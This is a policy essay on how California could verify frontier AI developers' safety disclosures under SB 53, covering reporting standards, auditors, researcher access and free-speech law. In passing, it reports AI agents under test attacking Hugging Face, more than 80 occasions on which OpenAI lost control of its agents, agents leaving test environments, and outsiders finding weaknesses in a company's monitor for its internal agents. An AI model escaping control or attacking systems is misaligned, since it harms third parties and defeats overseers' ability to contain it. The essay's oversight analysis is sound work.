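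Reed and colleagues examined only three cards, all for models that have since been replaced, and all three researchers had helped write the standard. Broader evidence comes from medicine, where many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. In a 2012 review, Lucy Turner and colleagues found that trial reports in those journals tended to be more complete, although many still left out important items.

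STREAM deliberately grades only how tests are reported. A developer could earn full marks for a test that is far too easy, as long as it disclosed enough for an expert to notice. STREAM also covers only the tests a developer reports, so it would not reveal one the developer left out.

### Facts about models used inside the company

SB 53 does not specify which facts large developers must include in their regular summaries of internal risk for the Office of Emergency Services (OES). Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, offer a list of questions that OES could use. They give priority to four:

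- What worrying behavior does the developer monitor its models for, and what will it do if it finds any?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the code that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question suits a non-specialist best. Suppose a developer reports that people reviewed 90% of these changes in one quarter and 40% two quarters later. An OES analyst may not know whether 40% is dangerous, but she can see that the number fell and ask why. She can also compare it with other developers' numbers, if they all count reviews the same way. The definition of "reviewed" matters because an engineer who approves a thousand lines of code after a brief look has technically reviewed them.

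Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of AI changes significantly. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But a false answer puts a company at risk only if the truth is likely to come out, through an incident, an employee or an inspection. Mandatory questions can also discourage companies from investigating things they would then have to report.

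The list might also have missed the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the importance of the work a model does, such as AI research or maintaining a developer's core systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so OpenAI could have argued that they were not internally deployed. A rule for California should explicitly cover models under test, especially when the developer has switched off their safeguards.

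Nobody has tried the list yet, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Trying it would take OES little extra work, because developers already have to send the summaries. But SB 53 does not let OES demand additional documents, so the Legislature would probably have to require developers to answer the questions.

### Fuller versions for officials

Some of the most useful facts are also the most dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a company screens requests about pathogens could show an attacker how to get around the screening. Commercial details, such as how much computing power a company uses for a new model, could help its competitors.

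Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving regulators or trusted outside evaluators the details. The EU already works roughly this way, because developers that sign its Code of Practice send the AI Office their full frameworks. In California, developers must keep the unredacted text, but SB 53 gives no official a right to request it.

With that right, a state lawyer could compare the two versions and check whether the redactions match the company's stated reasons. Spotting an obvious mismatch would take little technical skill. If a company blacked out a paragraph to protect "public safety" and the paragraph turned out to describe an embarrassing test result, the lawyer could see the problem without a biologist's help. The proposed duty to list every change to a framework would help her in the same way.

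McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, read the sensitive technical details and state in the system card that it has done so. A biologist there could confirm that a redacted question was realistic. Readers would have to trust the biologist, but they would know who had checked the question.

A state archive of every developer's safeguards would attract hackers. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the documents on the developer's premises instead of keeping copies, although this would make it harder to compare companies. Confidential versions also would not help journalists and watchdogs, who have so far found most of the apparent breaches of developers' frameworks.

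### Giving outside researchers a legal right of access

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI have access because the company agreed to it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates social media and other online services, gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants private data to study a serious risk, such as harm to children, applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organization, has no commercial interest in the result and can protect the data. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform may ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides whether to grant them.

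Under this arrangement, the regulator has to judge whether a research proposal is sound and whether the applicant is qualified, but it does not have to analyze the data. Making these judgments is easier than doing the research but still requires some knowledge of the field.

The Act shows how slowly such a right can take effect. The law entered into force in November 2022, but researchers could not request private data under it until October 29, 2025, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. Platforms also resisted a simpler duty to let researchers study public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Researchers have been able to request private data for only about a year, which is too little time to tell whether this makes platforms safer.

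A similar right for AI would let vetted researchers check whether disclosures are true. A researcher could request the logs of the more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents, and find out whether the incidents had a common cause. Outsiders given access voluntarily have already found problems that no system card would reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened.

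These cases show that skilled outsiders find flaws when a company lets them in, but not what would happen at a company that wanted to keep them out. Giving researchers access to AI models is also riskier than giving them access to social media data, because a researcher testing a model without safeguards may learn how to do what the safeguards prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the state's expert group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a more modest step, a "safe harbor" that would legally protect outside evaluators. This would help people who test public models but would not give anyone access to unreleased ones.

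### Who checks the auditor?

Auditors can go into a company, read its records and rerun some of its tests, which most officials cannot do. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of frontier models. California took a different approach with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not leave the industry to assess itself.

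A compliance audit is mainly a consistency check. For SB 53, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework. Legislators deleted annual audits of this kind from the bill. The advocacy group ARI warned in 2025 that without outside verification, the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The state's first lawsuit against a frontier developer did follow a public attack.

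An auditor with technical staff could also run truth checks. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official can tell good work from bad, the developer has an incentive to choose a lenient one, and auditors that find serious problems would lose clients to those that don't. The registry could help with independence, because an official without technical skills can find out whether an auditor owns shares in its client. It would help less with competence, which is harder to judge from an application form.

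Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some of the 473 factories in an experiment published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had technical staff repeat a random sample of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories polluted less.

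This is the best available evidence that an audit law can work, but the result depends on details that legislators tend to leave until later. California could assign auditors and collect their fees without employing AI experts, and would need experts only to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

Repeating an AI audit would be harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again, because experts disagree about how to test whether a model helps novices build a weapon. Two honest auditors might get different answers, or agree because they made the same mistake. For the next few years, auditors will probably be more reliable at judging whether a company did what it promised than whether its models are safe.

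### Why free-speech law favors facts

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny:** The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test.
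- **Intermediate scrutiny:** This applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review:** This is the most lenient test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

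*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* shows that a single required phrase can lead a court to strike down part of a disclosure rule. Under a 2010 law, companies that used tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had to investigate whether the minerals had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down this requirement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015 over a dissent. The majority thought the phrase made companies confess that their products were morally tainted, which went beyond reporting a fact. The court left in place the duties to investigate the minerals and file a report.

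The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. California had required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it would have made companies take positions on politically charged subjects. But they suggested that a state could require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

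Keeping a report confidential may not solve the problem. The same court blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, even though the assessments would have gone only to the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court objected to making businesses "opine on" the risk of harmful content.

A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure is the clearest guide so far. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let California require large companies to publish their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court also found that the state probably could not require them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. It considered the risk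 reports too predictive and subjective. The judge who dissented in part would have blocked the companies' own emissions figures as well. A larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change the result.

The next test is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare AI products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient test. He also warned that xAI might still win. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of its arguments at a hearing on November 18. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies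 to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A win for California would only keep the law in force during the case.

xAI's trade-secret argument against the law rests on the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. A state can reduce this risk by collecting sensitive facts confidentially, even though confidentiality may not answer the free-speech objection.

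Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and to tie those facts to the company's products. This also suits a regulator with few specialists, because it can check a number more easily than an opinion. The table applies their advice to AI safety.

| Subject | Safer demand: a fact | Riskier demand: an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Biology test | The model's score, the number of questions and the experts' score | Whether the model gives novices meaningful help |
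| Internal use | The share of changes to training code that a person reviewed | Whether human oversight is sufficient |
| Loss of control | How many times agents left a test environment | Whether this increased catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards | How many attacks outside testers tried and how many succeeded | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework resembles a request for existing policies, which the Ninth Circuit seemed willing to let states make, although SB 53 also makes a developer write a framework if it has none. The required summary of catastrophic risk assessments is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it includes predictions about what other people might do with a model. California could reply that the assessment concerns the developer's own product and the tests it ran, but no court has settled the question.

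Even STREAM, which lists mostly facts to report, includes two matters of opinion: predictions about how future models will perform and notable disagreements about the results. A legislature that turned the list into law might do better to leave those two voluntary.

Factual disclosures can be long too. A system card with ten benchmarks could need well over a hundred answers to meet the standard, and American annual reports became longer and vaguer as the SEC added requirements. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden with a three-page template, and they think a few sentences are enough for many items. Fixed fields should also stay useful longer than free text, because software can compare them from one system card to the next.

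### Why not just hire people who can test models?

Each of these remedies leaves the hardest judgments to someone outside the state government. If a developer's auditor says a biology test was sound and a vetted researcher says it was too easy, an official who cannot test the model has no good way to choose between them, even with more disclosure. An official who could run a harder test herself might settle the disagreement in a week, and developers would know that she could. She could also look for dangers that reporting forms don't cover. Critics of SB 53's approach see this as a reason to fund government evaluators before spending money on paperwork.

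The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, which supports SB 53, also recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation. But officials who can test models will still have to choose a few claims to check. Apollo Research is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, which is 24 person-months of work. At that rate, examining four claims at each of five developers would keep ten people busy for a year, and the state's three requests for SB 53 came to only 11 positions in total. Standard fields and confidential reports would help officials choose which claims to check. They would also need the developer to disclose the model version, the safeguards and the test conditions before they could tell whether their result contradicted the published one.

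Published facts also let outsiders check the testers, who may be wrong or under political pressure. With these changes, California would need fewer experts, but it would still need some. The Gujarat audits improved partly because the auditors knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. A team of five or six evaluators could similarly recheck the most important or disputed AI results. Without such a team, the state would have to hire an outside expert for each dispute, and its own officials could not tell whether the expert had done the job well.
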